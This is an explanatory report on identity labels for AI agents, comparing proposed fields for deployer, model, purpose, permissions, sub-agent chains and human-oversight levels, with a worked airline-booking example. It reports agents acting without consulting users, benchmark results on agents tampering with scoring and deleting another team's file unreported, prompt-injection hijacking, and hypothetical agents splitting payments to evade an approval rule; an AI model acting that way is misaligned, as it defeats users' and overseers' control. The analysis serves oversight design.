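# Labels for AI agents: using purpose, capabilities and human oversight to decide how far to trust them

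## What is an agent label, and why do services want one?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and takes actions for someone, such as browsing, buying or sending messages. An agent label identifies one agent and makes statements about it, called attributes, such as who runs it or whether a person approves its actions. The other party can read the label before dealing with the agent. Researchers published a full proposal for such labels in 2024, when agents still struggled to operate ordinary web pages. By autumn 2026, bank customers were giving agents their account passwords, and the banks could not tell the agents from the customers.

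Suppose a customer gives an AI assistant her bank username and password and asks it to watch her spending. Once the assistant logs in, the bank is dealing with an agent that has all of the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. In the log, a transfer the agent decided on looks the same as one the customer typed. The one-time code that many banks send to a phone doesn't prevent this, since the customer can pass that on too.

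In October 2026 CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* described agents of this kind at several large US banks. Most were following their users' instructions, but some were not, including one that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. A senior bank official cited in Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) said it was difficult to tell one agent from another, and to tell an agent the customer had authorised from one that had gone rogue. Two banks have dealt with this uncertainty by contract. JPMorgan Chase's terms from January 2027 treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own, and Wells Fargo's new terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer.

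The same thing happens inside companies. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns its customers against letting agents reuse employees' credentials, because nobody reading the audit log can then tell the agent's actions from the employee's.

### The parties

Suppose a software travel agent may search for flights and hold fares freely but must ask before paying more than $200. The traveller is its user, the person or organisation it acts for (some documents say "principal"). The company that runs it is the deployer, which other writers call the operator or provider. A traveller who runs the agent on her own computer is both user and deployer. The airline's website is the service, the party that must decide whether to deal with the agent. A service can also be a bank, a programming interface or another agent.

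Thousands of people may use the same travel product, and each running copy, with its own user and history, is an instance. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats an instance as roughly one chat session with a chatbot, and argues for identifying instances because copies of the same product can behave differently. One user may give unusual instructions, an attacker may hijack another user's copy, and a third copy may malfunction. An airline that knows only the product's name cannot tell which of these copies it is dealing with.

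The $200 rule makes this a human-in-the-loop agent, which must get a person's approval before some or all of its actions. Without the rule, the same software would be a fully autonomous agent, which acts without a person approving individual actions. The airline would receive identical requests from both until payment, and possibly afterward.

### Authentication, verification and authorisation

A service that meets an agent has three questions to settle, and a password login runs them together.

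- Authentication: who holds this credential? A credential is whatever the agent presents, such as a password, a key or a signed document.
- Verification: is the claim behind the credential true?
- Authorisation: what may the agent do here?

Suppose the airline receives a label, signed by the deployer, stating that the agent asks its user before paying more than $200. The airline can check the signature to confirm that the deployer issued the label. The signature is no evidence that the deployer built in the approval step, which has to be verified separately. The airline decides whether the agent may hold six seats at a time, within whatever the user has allowed. The user gives that permission through delegation, a recorded grant that lets the agent act within stated limits. The bank had no such record, and it treated a correct password as both proof of identity and permission for everything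 in the account.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, treats authorisation as the question that matters to a service, meaning whether an agent may take a particular action for a particular person at a particular time. The service also needs authentication to identify both the agent's software and the person who delegated to it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) similarly says that outsiders should be able to confirm that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific user, and that it has permission for the action in question. A fully autonomous agent could pass all of these checks, because they don't cover how closely anyone watches it.

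Here, "verification" means checking whether a label's contents are accurate. Chan and colleagues set that question aside and call a label "verifiable" if it reaches the service unaltered, comes from its claimed author and belongs to the agent instance presenting it.

### Why older signals fall short

Websites have sorted their visitors for decades. Most of their methods were designed to distinguish people from simple bots, or one paying customer from another.

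A browser or bot identifies itself in each request with a line of text called a user-agent string. Nothing checks this string, so any scraper can send the one used by Chrome or Google's crawler, as Srinivasan (2026) points out in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*. Agents that aren't designed to deceive often send a browser's string too, because they work inside a real browser. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced website visits to the chatbots that used the content, and found that visits for one chatbot, Solar, carried the strings of Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a US lawsuit centred on one developer's choice not to identify its shopping agent in the string.

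A site can use a robots.txt file to list what bots should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. The file also gives the site no information about the bots that visit.

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, relied on tasks that were easy for people and hard for computers. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) describes those tasks as now easy for both, so the test looks for odd behaviour instead. Even a sound CAPTCHA checks only one moment of a session, so the traveller can solve it herself and let the agent carry on for the next hour.

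An API key is a secret string that a program sends with its requests to a service. Static keys "do not prove identity", according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), because anyone who gets hold of the key can use it. At best, the key identifies an account. If the traveller runs two agents on one key, the airline sees one customer. The hotel she books with has issued a different key, so the two companies have no common name for an agent that has misbehaved at both.

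A service can also try to identify agents by their behaviour. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a decoy website and had seven browsing agents and 56 students use it to book flights, shop and post in a forum. The browser's technical traits separated the groups only moderately well, partly because three of the agents shared the same traits on some machines. Behaviour separated them almost perfectly. Some agents pasted text all at once, others typed with gaps of a few milliseconds between keys, and they scrolled in jumps. Commercial detection did much worse. The product from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, caught one of the seven agents.

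This is good evidence that services can recognise agents, but it covers only one site and the agents of early 2026. Wang and colleagues expect that later agents may behave more like people. Even with a perfect detector, the airline would know that the visitor was an agent, and probably which product it was, but not who the user was or whether she had to approve the payment.

### IDs for AI systems

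Chan and colleagues proposed supplying that information directly through an "ID", a container for an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string for each instance. In the simplest version, it has two parts, one shared by every instance of a system and one unique to the instance. The attributes can be almost anything useful, from the system's documentation to its past incidents, and the ID can either hold them or link to them.

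Chan and colleagues compare the ID with an aircraft's tail number. A tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747, for example, and an inspector can use it to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history as well as facts about the type. They also compare the ID with an HTTPS certificate, a digital document that a browser uses to confirm that it has reached the real site of, say, a bank. No central authority forced websites to adopt HTTPS, but browsers and search engines favoured the sites that had it. Chan and colleagues think that services could put similar pressure on deployers.

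Neither comparison fits perfectly. An aircraft keeps its history through years of service, but a user can create a new agent instance by opening a new chat, and a bad record doesn't carry over unless the deployer links the two instances. Chan and colleagues recommend that deployers link instances where they can, but concede that a user could evade this by copying the old inputs into a new instance by hand. An HTTPS certificate authenticates a web address, so a dishonest shop can have a valid one.

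In one of the paper's scenarios, a user leaves an agent running across many websites to collect recommendations. It malfunctions, by chance or through prompt injection (text planted by an attacker that the agent takes for an instruction), and starts spamming forums and flooding services with malformed requests. Each service could cancel the agent's API token or block its internet address, but the agent could still move on to the next service. With an ID, every service can block the same instance and report it to the deployer, who sees several complaints about one identifier and can shut it down. This works even if the user isn't paying attention, but it depends on the deployer responding, and according to the paper, some may not.

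The scam-call scenario is harder because the user is the culprit. He directs an agent to create sub-agents, perhaps with several deployers, to make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from sub-agent to parent agent to user. Chan and colleagues claim only a modest gain, since investigators might also find him through internet addresses, though more slowly. A scammer will also prefer a deployer that issues no IDs, or will run the agents himself. The suggested answer is for the telephone company to require an ID before it connects an agent.

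The paper recommends limited experiments with IDs, rather than IDs everywhere, in settings where an agent can do a lot of harm, such as large payments and contact with people. Services in those settings could slow down agents that have no ID, but should still serve them. One reason for caution is that people who run their own agents might have no easy way to get an ID, and would be locked out if services required one. Another is that if an attacker can pass off his agent as someone else's, trusting the ID too much leads to accusations against the wrong user.

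### Between blocking and admitting

Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* describes the two options a consumer business has today when it encounters an agent. It can block the agent and perhaps lose the sale to a competitor, or it can let the agent sign in as the customer. If it does the latter and an order goes wrong, its records will list the customer as the one who placed it. The article announces a product meant to offer a third option.

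JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup already give outside agents limited access. Neither bank lets them log in to accounts, but both let customers share read-only data through approved connectors, so an agent can see a balance but cannot move money. The level of access depends on the channel, so every agent that uses a connector gets the same treatment, however carefully its user supervises it.

Labels would let a service decide how much access to give each agent. The airline might let any agent search, but more slowly if it has no label, and let an agent hold fares if its label names a deployer the airline can contact. For a $500 payment, it could require a record of the traveller's approval. If an agent malfunctioned, it would lose access, but the traveller and everyone else's agents could still log in.

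Labels would not remove every reason for refusing agents. National Law Review lists among the banks' concerns that agents will move idle balances from accounts paying about 0.1 percent into ones paying 3.3 percent or more, which by one estimate would cost banks $47 billion a year. A label showing that an agent is honest and well supervised would not address this concern, because such an agent would move the money just as efficiently.

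### Signatures and attestations

A plain-text label would be as easy to copy as a user-agent string. The usual remedy is a digital signature, a code that shows who signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer has two mathematically related keys, a private key, which they keep secret, and a public key, which they publish. The signer's software computes the code from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the code matches the message. If someone changes "$200" to "$2,000" in the travel agent's label, the check fails. Srinivasan compares a signed label to a police badge that a passer-by can look up, and an unsigned one to a man in a costume shouting that he is a policeman. The passer-by needs a trustworthy place to look up the badge. For websites, organisations called certificate authorities confirm who owns a site before issuing the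 certificate that ties a public key to it. A signature doesn't help if the private key is stolen or the signer is lying.

An attestation is a party's signed statement that a claim is true. Its reliability depends on that party's knowledge and honesty. Chan and colleagues give the example of an auditor who searches an agent's interaction history for prompt injections and, finding none, adds a certificate to the agent's ID. The auditor can attest to this because it has read the history, including any private matters the user discussed with the agent. The travel agent's deployer is well placed to know whether the $200 check exists, but it also has a commercial interest in the airline believing that it does.

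Facts about an agent are easiest to establish inside the organisation that runs it. South discusses SPIFFE, a framework that issues identities to running software automatically. It can vouch for a program because whoever operates SPIFFE controls the machines on which the program runs. A third party that can't see those machines can't vouch for the program in this way. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a NIST project to help access systems tell agents from people and manage what agents may do, from actions that a person approves to fully autonomous ones. The outline drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's first phase covers the easier case of agents within enterprises and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources,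 such as a stranger's travel agent contacting an airline.

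## What information should a label carry?

In the February 2026 outline that drew those responses, Booth and colleagues asked what metadata an agent's identity needs, and whether that metadata should stay fixed or change with each task. They also asked whether to tie an identity to particular hardware, software or organisations, and how an agent could convey the intent of its actions. According to the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, the part of NIST that runs the project, has since released a summary of the comments and is still accepting more.

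In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID, which makes software for digital credentials, recommends naming the organisation that owns the agent, the hardware and software the agent runs on, what it may do, and the chain of delegation back to a legally responsible person. The company would keep the agent's identity for the long term but issue permissions for one task or session at a time. Its list includes neither the agent's purpose nor how closely anyone oversees it.

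A longer list of fields isn't necessarily better, because the deployer has to keep every field accurate and the service has to read each one and decide whether to believe it. Some fields also reveal private information about the user. A field is worth including if the service would act differently after reading it, but its value also depends on who knows the information, how soon it goes out of date and how precisely it can be stated.

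### Four designs compared

Chan and colleagues describe kinds of attribute, with examples, and leave whoever builds the system to choose which to use. Later papers list specific fields. *AgentFacts* (Grogan, 2025) proposes a form with 79 fields in ten parts, modelled on the nutrition table on a food packet. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) adds fields for agents to OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people log in to one site with an account from another.

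A fourth design builds on OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may use your account. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) describes a token, a signed file that an issuer gives the agent for one task and that the agent presents with each request. The token has separate sections for the agent, its task, its permitted actions, oversight, delegation, network restrictions and logging. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Such drafts carry no endorsement and lapse after six months, and this version expired on August 6, 2026.

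| Attribute | Chan and colleagues | Grogan | Nagabhushanaradhya | Cruz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Name, as an example | No separate field | "Provider", required | "Operator" |
| Model | System card | Ten fields, from provider to safety tests | Name required, version recommended | Provider, name and version |
| Purpose | None listed | "Scope of work" | Text, recommended | Compulsory |
| Capabilities | System card | Tools, data formats, languages, expertise | List, recommended | Permitted actions |
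| Limits of delegation | None listed | Permissions with scope and expiry | Optional | Attached to each action |
| Parent and child agents | Links to both | No field | Chain, optional | Chain and depth |
| Incidents | Record at several levels | Error rate, reputation score | No field | No field |
| Test results | Evaluation results | Safety, bias and accuracy | No field | No field |
| Oversight | None listed | Ambient, supervised or autonomous | One possible agent type | Actions that need approval |

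The labels proposed by Chan and colleagues and by Grogan mostly describe the agent as a product, while Cruz's mostly describes the agent's current task. An airline would learn an agent's median response time and software licences from a complete AgentFacts form, but not whose trip it was booking. It would learn the agent's task from Cruz's token, but nothing about how similar agents had behaved.

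The Agent Card is narrower in scope and lists what an agent offers and how to connect to it. It is part of A2A, a protocol for agents from different makers to work together, which Google announced in April 2025. Grogan would put the card in the capabilities part of AgentFacts and add information on verification, compliance and governance around it.

### Who runs the agent, and who answers for it

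The airline learns from the deployer's name whom to contact, bill or block. The deployer knows its own name, which rarely changes and can be given exactly as a registered company name or web domain. It is less clear which company to name. Nagabhushanaradhya requires a "provider" field, defined as the organisation that creates, trains, deploys or hosts the agent. If a travel company builds its agent on Google's model and runs it in Amazon's cloud, the field could name any of the three. The airline needs the travel company's name, because that company can stop one instance without stopping thousands of others. Grogan includes no field for the deployer, though a web address used as the agent's identifier could reveal it.

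In the Internet-Draft *Agent Attribution Header Fields*, Chuang and Gustafsson (June 2026), both at Google, propose that labels on email also name a person. An agent's message would carry an "Agent-of" header with the email addresses of the humans responsible for it, so that someone who receives unwanted mail can write to a person who can stop it. A second header, which only machines read, can describe more complicated arrangements. When one agent creates another, the new agent should receive the names too.

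The receiving mail system must check a signature from the sender's mail domain and confirm that the responsible person's address matches that domain. This makes it hard for a sender to name a stranger at another company as the responsible person. Chuang and Gustafsson still treat the header as a claim by the sender and state that its presence doesn't make a message trustworthy.

An airline does not need a traveller's email address to show fares. Chan and colleagues think a user identifier may belong in a label only where the stakes are high, and that some details may be suitable only for government authorities. For a fare search, the label could carry an account reference that only the deployer can match to a person. The airline would learn the traveller's name when it issued the ticket.

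### Model and version

The deployer knows which model its agent runs on and can identify it exactly by name and version number. This entry can quickly go out of date, because the deployer can switch models without changing anything the airline sees. If the token names a model, Cruz requires the service to check it against a list of models the service refuses.

A model's name can also carry information about its conduct. One benchmark in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, put 20 models through 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte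 file that another team was still using, and filed no report.

Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the rate of dishonest runs ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The developer's name alone would not have been enough, because Gray Swan measured 8.0 percent for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon. Nagabhushanaradhya requires the model's name but only recommends the version, so a label could omit the part that matters most.

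An airline has reason to care because an agent that cheats to finish a task might split a $380 fare into two payments of $190 so that neither triggers the $200 rule. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that agents meet such opportunities many times a day, so even a low rate of cheating leads to frequent dishonest acts.

However, the figures depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs but scored 11 percent on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes curb the behaviour, so the same model could behave differently for two deployers. *CheatBench* (2026) points out that a low score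 shows only that the agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that the testers had planted.

Resistance to attack needs its own test. When Gray Swan tried to change models' behaviour through instructions in the prompt, it succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Fakti.bg. The label should therefore give the exact model and version, but not the scores. The airline can then look up the current results that bear on its own risks, instead of relying on a deployer that would naturally quote the most flattering test. A public ranking of models won't include results for the finished agent, with its tools and instructions, so the deployer has to link to those.

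### Purpose

Purpose matters when a service's rules depend on the reason for a request. A hospital might release records for research but not for marketing, and an airline might welcome agents that book flights but not agents that collect fares for a rival. Cruz makes purpose compulsory because of what the draft calls purpose drift, as when an issuer grants a token for public health research and the agent uses it to extract sensitive data.

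The deployer knows the traveller's purpose only from what she typed, which may not be true. The scam caller in Chan and colleagues' scenario could describe his calls as customer outreach, and an honest deployer would pass that description on.

Nagabhushanaradhya's purpose field is a text description, while Cruz's sample token has a short code, "research_and_draft_article". Free text can be very exact, as when the traveller writes "get my mother to Lisbon before her operation on the 12th". But the airline would probably need another AI model to judge whether a request fits that description, and the airline would learn about the operation. A code is easier to compare and reveals less, but the two sides must first agree on a list of codes, and a code broad enough for everyone to use covers very different behaviour. "Book travel" covers making one fare search or 40,000, and holding one seat or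 holding twenty and dropping nineteen at the deadline.

An agent can also drift into wrongdoing by small steps without anyone intending it. A traveller asks the travel agent for the cheapest fare, and it finds a discount for island residents. It looks up who qualifies, opens the application form and falsely declares the traveller a resident. Although the last step is fraud, every step serves the stated purpose, and the label stays the same throughout.

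A list of permitted actions is easier to enforce than a declared purpose. The agent in Cruz's sample token works for a blogging company. It may search the web only on one domain and at most 50 times an hour, and it may create articles only as drafts. The service compares the name of each requested action with the names on the list and refuses unless one matches exactly. If one does, the service checks every constraint attached to that action and refuses if any fails. These checks require no interpretation, but Cruz also requires services to reject requests that clearly fall outside the declared purpose, and there the service must judge for itself what is clear.

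A list's weakness is that someone has to write it before the agent starts work. Booth and colleagues asked how to keep an agent's permissions to a minimum when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. A list that is too short leaves the agent stuck halfway through a booking, while one that is too long allows actions nobody had in mind. A list also can't distinguish a fare search to plan a holiday from one to build a rival's database, since the action is the same.

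An airline would do best to enforce the list on every request and use the purpose to decide beforehand whether the list is reasonable. An agent that is only comparing fares, for example, doesn't need to pay. The purpose is also useful afterwards, when a person has to judge whether the agent did what its user asked.

### Capabilities

These designs use the word "capability" for the model's abilities, the reach of the agent's tools and the agent's permissions.

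A model's abilities, such as writing working code or finding flaws in a website, come mainly from its training. Its developer and outside testers know them best, though incompletely, and an agent's abilities change when the deployer switches models. The agent's tools, which might include a browser, an email account and a saved payment card, depend on how the deployer and user set it up. The deployer can list them exactly, but the list is out of date as soon as the user connects another. The user and the deployer also set the agent's permissions, which can change from one session to the next and can be stated precisely, for example as a spending limit in dollars.

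Grogan puts the three in separate parts of the form. Cruz and SpruceID use "capability" to mean a permission. Nagabhushanaradhya asks for a list of identifiers for the agent's capabilities, so a service that reads "payment" in that list can't tell whether the agent is able to pay or is allowed to.

The airline needs to know the agent's permissions to decide on a request, and its tools to judge how much damage it could do if hijacked. After a prompt injection, an agent that can both read bookings and send email might email out a passenger's passport details, which an agent that can only search fares could not do. The model's abilities matter mostly because a more skilled agent is more likely to find a way around the rules.

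Permissions alone are therefore a poor guide to what an agent might do. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit a vulnerability or find leftover credentials that give it more access. An agent that runs on the traveller's own computer under her account can reach nearly everything she can. Booth and colleagues also raise the problem of how to reassess permissions when an agent gains a new tool. Two sets of data can be harmless separately but sensitive once an agent combines them.

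### Limits and sub-agents

Limits on what the user has delegated are the easiest attributes to state precisely, but they can change quickly. Grogan describes a financial firm whose agent has wider permissions during business hours, when a supervisor is available, and may write to the official reporting system only as the quarterly deadline approaches. A label that recorded these permissions only once would be out of date when business hours ended.

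Cruz defines standard limits for how often an agent may send requests, which web domains it may use, at what times, from which countries and with how much data, but not for how much money it may spend. The sample token lists payment as an action that needs human approval, without giving an amount. The travel agent's $200 rule would therefore become a rule that the traveller approves every payment, including $15 for a window seat. Cruz allows industry groups to add limits, so airlines and travel companies could agree on one for payments.

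Another difficulty is that Cruz applies request limits to each token separately, so an agent with two tokens for the same trip could search twice as often unless the issuer noticed and refused the second token.

The same problem arises when an agent hands part of its work to others, as when the travel agent creates a sub-agent to find a hotel. In both Cruz's and Nagabhushanaradhya's designs, the sub-agent's token can include a chain that lists each handover in order. The service checks that the chain has no gaps and is within the allowed length, and that no agent passed on more authority than it had. An airline might accept a payment from the original agent but not from a sub-agent two steps down. Chan and colleagues would also list the agents that an instance has created, although that list goes out of date whenever the instance creates another.

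Checking each handover separately does not limit what the sub-agents can spend in total. The travel agent may spend $200 without asking, so it can give each of five sub-agents the same limit, with a shorter time to use it. Each handover passes the check, but together the sub-agents can spend $1,000 before the traveller approves anything.

### Incident history

A record of past incidents could change whether the airline admits an agent. The deployer collects complaints, but many victims never report their experiences, and the airline knows only about its own, so no single party knows about every incident. New incidents can happen at any time, so the label should link to the record instead of copying it.

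According to Chan and colleagues, the record can cover one instance, one user, every instance with a certain kind of instruction, or a whole system. They give the example of all incidents between hospitals and one dated version of GPT-4. A new instance of the travel agent would have an empty record. Its user's record would be more informative but would also reveal more about her. The product's record is the most useful for an airline dealing with the agent for the first time, and it doesn't reveal anything about individual users. Chan and colleagues expect instance records to become more useful as agents run for longer.

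Incident counts are imprecise because there is no agreed definition of an incident. They also mislead without the total number of tasks, since twelve complaints are a good record for a million bookings and a terrible one for forty. Grogan's form has a single reputation score, which a service can read quickly, but the score doesn't show whether the agent lost points for slow replies or for spending money without permission.

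### Oversight level

The airline would use the oversight level to decide whether to accept a payment straight away or ask for evidence of approval. The deployer knows what approval steps it built, but only the traveller knows whether she reads the requests before agreeing to them.

Nagabhushanaradhya handles oversight badly because it mixes an agent's work and its independence in one field. The standard values for an agent's type include "coding" and "retrieval" as well as "autonomous" and "supervised", so a supervised coding agent can be labeled as only one of the two. Grogan gives oversight its own field, with the values ambient, supervised and autonomous, but "supervised" would fit both an agent whose user approves every click and one whose user checks on it once a day. Cruz lists the actions that need approval, which is more precise because the airline can compare the list with the request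 it has received.

### A label for the travel agent

The following label describes an agent from an invented company, Northway Travel, that is about to pay for a flight. Entries marked "fixed" stay the same from one session to the next until Northway changes the product.

| Field | Entry | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Northway Travel, with an address for complaints | Fixed |
| Product | Northway Trip Agent, version 4.2 | Fixed |
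| Model | Google Gemini 4 Neon | Fixed |
| Tools | Browser, email, saved payment card | Fixed |
| Incidents and tests | Link to the product's record | Fixed link, changing contents |
| Oversight | User approves first if total payments would pass $200 | Fixed |
| Instance | trip-agent-7c41 | Per session |
| User | Account reference, without a name | Per session |
| Purpose | Book a return flight, Boston to Lisbon, March 4 to 11 | Per session |
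| Permitted actions | Search fares, hold fares, pay for a held fare | Per session |
| Limits | Two holds at a time, $900 in total, expires after one hour | Per session |
| Parent and sub-agents | No parent; may create sub-agents, which may not create others | Per session |
| Request | Pay $480 for a held fare | Per action |
| Spent so far | $0, including sub-agents | Per action |
| Approval | User approved this payment at 2:32 p.m. | Per action |

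The $200 rule applies to the running total. If the agent split a $380 fare into two payments of $190, the second would need approval, and so would any payment by a sub-agent that took the total past $200. The airline can't calculate this total because it doesn't see what the agent has paid a hotel, so it depends on Northway to keep count.

Some services need only part of the label. For a fare search, the airline might need only the deployer, the model, the instance and the permitted actions. It could also store the fixed entries and reread them occasionally. Grogan gives each part of the form its own expiry time, so performance figures might expire after a few minutes and a compliance certificate after several months.

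The per-action entries have to be new for each action, because the fixed and per-session entries won't change if an attacker hijacks the agent mid-session. The airline's best chance of noticing the attack is to spot a request that doesn't fit the trip or a payment the traveller hasn't approved.

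## How can a label state the degree of human oversight?

The Northway label has two entries on oversight, one for the rule that the traveller approves spending above $200 and one for her approval of a $480 payment. A single field, "human in the loop: yes or no", would be shorter but of little use to the airline. Like "supervised" in Grogan's form, "yes" would cover agents with very different amounts of supervision, including one that asks only before spending $5,000. Neither answer would be right for the whole Northway trip, because the agent asks before it pays $480 for a flight but could buy a $60 train ticket to the airport without asking. A deployer that wants better access for its agent will choose "yes" wherever the definition is loose enough to allow it.

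### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents on five levels by the role the user plays while the agent works. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies to sort their own agents by risk, has since adopted these levels. The table applies them to the same trip, a $480 return flight from Boston to Lisbon.

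| Level | User's role | How the booking goes | How the traveller can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She searches, picks the flight and pays. The agent suggests searches and summarises fare rules when she asks. | She is in charge throughout |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. It compares flights while she looks for a hotel. | She can take over the agent's work at any time |
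| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and searches. It asks whether she would rather arrive early or pay less. | She can pause it and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the flight. It contacts her only if it gets stuck, needs a password or wants permission to pay. | She answers when it asks |
| 5 | Observer | The agent chooses the flight and pays. She can read its log. | She can only shut it down |

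Levels 3 and 4 differ in the kind of question the agent asks. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent writes a report on the economic effects of AI. At level 3 it may ask what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

At any of the first four levels, the traveller may have agreed to pay the $480 before the airline receives it. A yes-or-no field would group all four levels together, although at level 1 she compared the flights herself and at level 4 she may have seen only one.

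Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement, and they treat it as something developers choose. They distinguish it from capability, which is how well the agent performs, and from agency, which is its capacity to act intentionally. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

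The distinction between capability and autonomy matters to an airline because the autonomy level alone is a poor guide to risk. A fare tracker that can only read prices may run for months at level 5 and do little harm. Northway's agent has a browser, an email account and a payment card, so it could do far more damage even at level 4. If Northway switches to a better model, the agent becomes more capable, but its autonomy stays the same unless Northway also changes when the agent has to ask.

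The levels also combine how often an agent asks with how far the user can interfere. Suppose an agent books whole trips without asking anything, but the traveller can take over its browser whenever she likes. The ability to take over belongs to level 2. The lack of questions suggests level 5, but that level by definition leaves the user no control except an off-switch, so the agent doesn't fit either level.

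### The same agent on other scales

People were grading levels of automation long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea equipment, and also cites the levels of driving automation used for cars. Several newer scales for agents have about five levels, but the levels on one scale don't correspond to those on another.

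*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ranks agents from A1 to A5 by how much accountability an organisation will accept for them. An A1 agent carries out a bounded task when a person tells it to. An A2 agent only makes recommendations, and people do everything else. An A3 agent carries out several steps under supervision, and each action must be approved by a person, reversible or safeguarded against harm. An A4 agent does open-ended work within fixed constraints, and A5 is informally called "mind off".

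On Feng and colleagues' scale, Northway's agent is at level 4, because it makes its own choices but asks the traveller about large payments. Its level on the other scale can change with the airline's refund policy, even if the agent itself stays the same. Buying a $150 refundable fare without asking is reversible, so it fits A3. If the fare is non-refundable and there is no other safeguard, the agent is at A4.

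The two scales can differ by more than one level. Suppose an agent buys refundable tickets all day while its user watches the log and can only shut it down. Feng and colleagues would put it at level 5, but it could qualify as A3 because someone is supervising and every purchase is reversible. A service that admitted agents "up to level 3" would accept or refuse this one depending on which scale the deployer had used.

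Using names instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem. In a scale by Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), "consultant" is level 2 and refers to the AI, which takes on a substantive role only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, "consultant" is level 3 and refers to the user, while the agent leads. "Fully autonomous" is just as unreliable. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), the highest level that has constraints is "full autonomy", yet a human can override the agent. *Defining AI Agents* says fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which can be true only under a strict definition, because agents that act without a person approving each step are already common.

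A label that gives a level of oversight therefore has to name the scale too. The airline still has to work out what that level means for a payment, and it would learn more from the facts the level is based on.

### Rule, facility and record

An entry about oversight could refer to any of three facts:

- A rule: the agent must get a person's approval before certain actions.
- A facility: a person can watch the agent, correct it or stop it.
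- A record: a named person approved this action at this time.

An agent can have one of these without the others. The traveller may have a stop button on her phone but be asleep, so the facility exists but nobody is using it. Northway may have a rule about payments above $200, but a bug may make its software skip it. The traveller may also approve a $90 purchase that the agent could have made without asking, which leaves a record that no rule required.

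The airline needs these facts at different moments. The rule helps it decide whether to deal with the agent at all, and the record helps it decide whether to accept the $480. If the agent starts holding dozens of seats, the airline needs to know about the facility for stopping it, including whether somebody can use it and how soon. On this point, "Northway staff can stop the agent at any hour" is a stronger statement than "User can stop the agent".

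The approval list in Cruz's token states only which actions need approval. The issuer signs the token, so a hijacked agent cannot remove an entry. If the agent requests a listed action, the service must not complete it automatically. It must return an error indicating that the action needs approval, preferably with a link to where someone can give it.

Cruz leaves the approval process out of scope but suggests that services could have the user log in again or use a separate approval system. The airline can tell from the list that somebody must approve the payment, but not who approved it, when they did it, what they saw, or whether anyone can stop the agent between payments. It can still enforce the rule itself by refusing to take the money, without relying on the agent to ask for approval.

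A record of human approval is only useful if the agent could not have produced it alone. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, argues that a password or a passkey (a login key stored on a device) can't show whether the person or the agent gave approval. iProov has released an open-source specification that relies on evidence an agent does not have, such as a live face. The company works in face verification, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the objection is sound for any agent that holds its user's credentials.

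### Actions and sessions

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy by the rights it exercises without a human involved at the moment of action, and treats autonomy as something to choose separately for each class of task. This suits the travel agent, because a single grade for the whole agent would either overstate how closely its searches are supervised or understate how closely its payments are.

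Even identical payments can need different treatment within an hour, because Northway's rule counts total spending.

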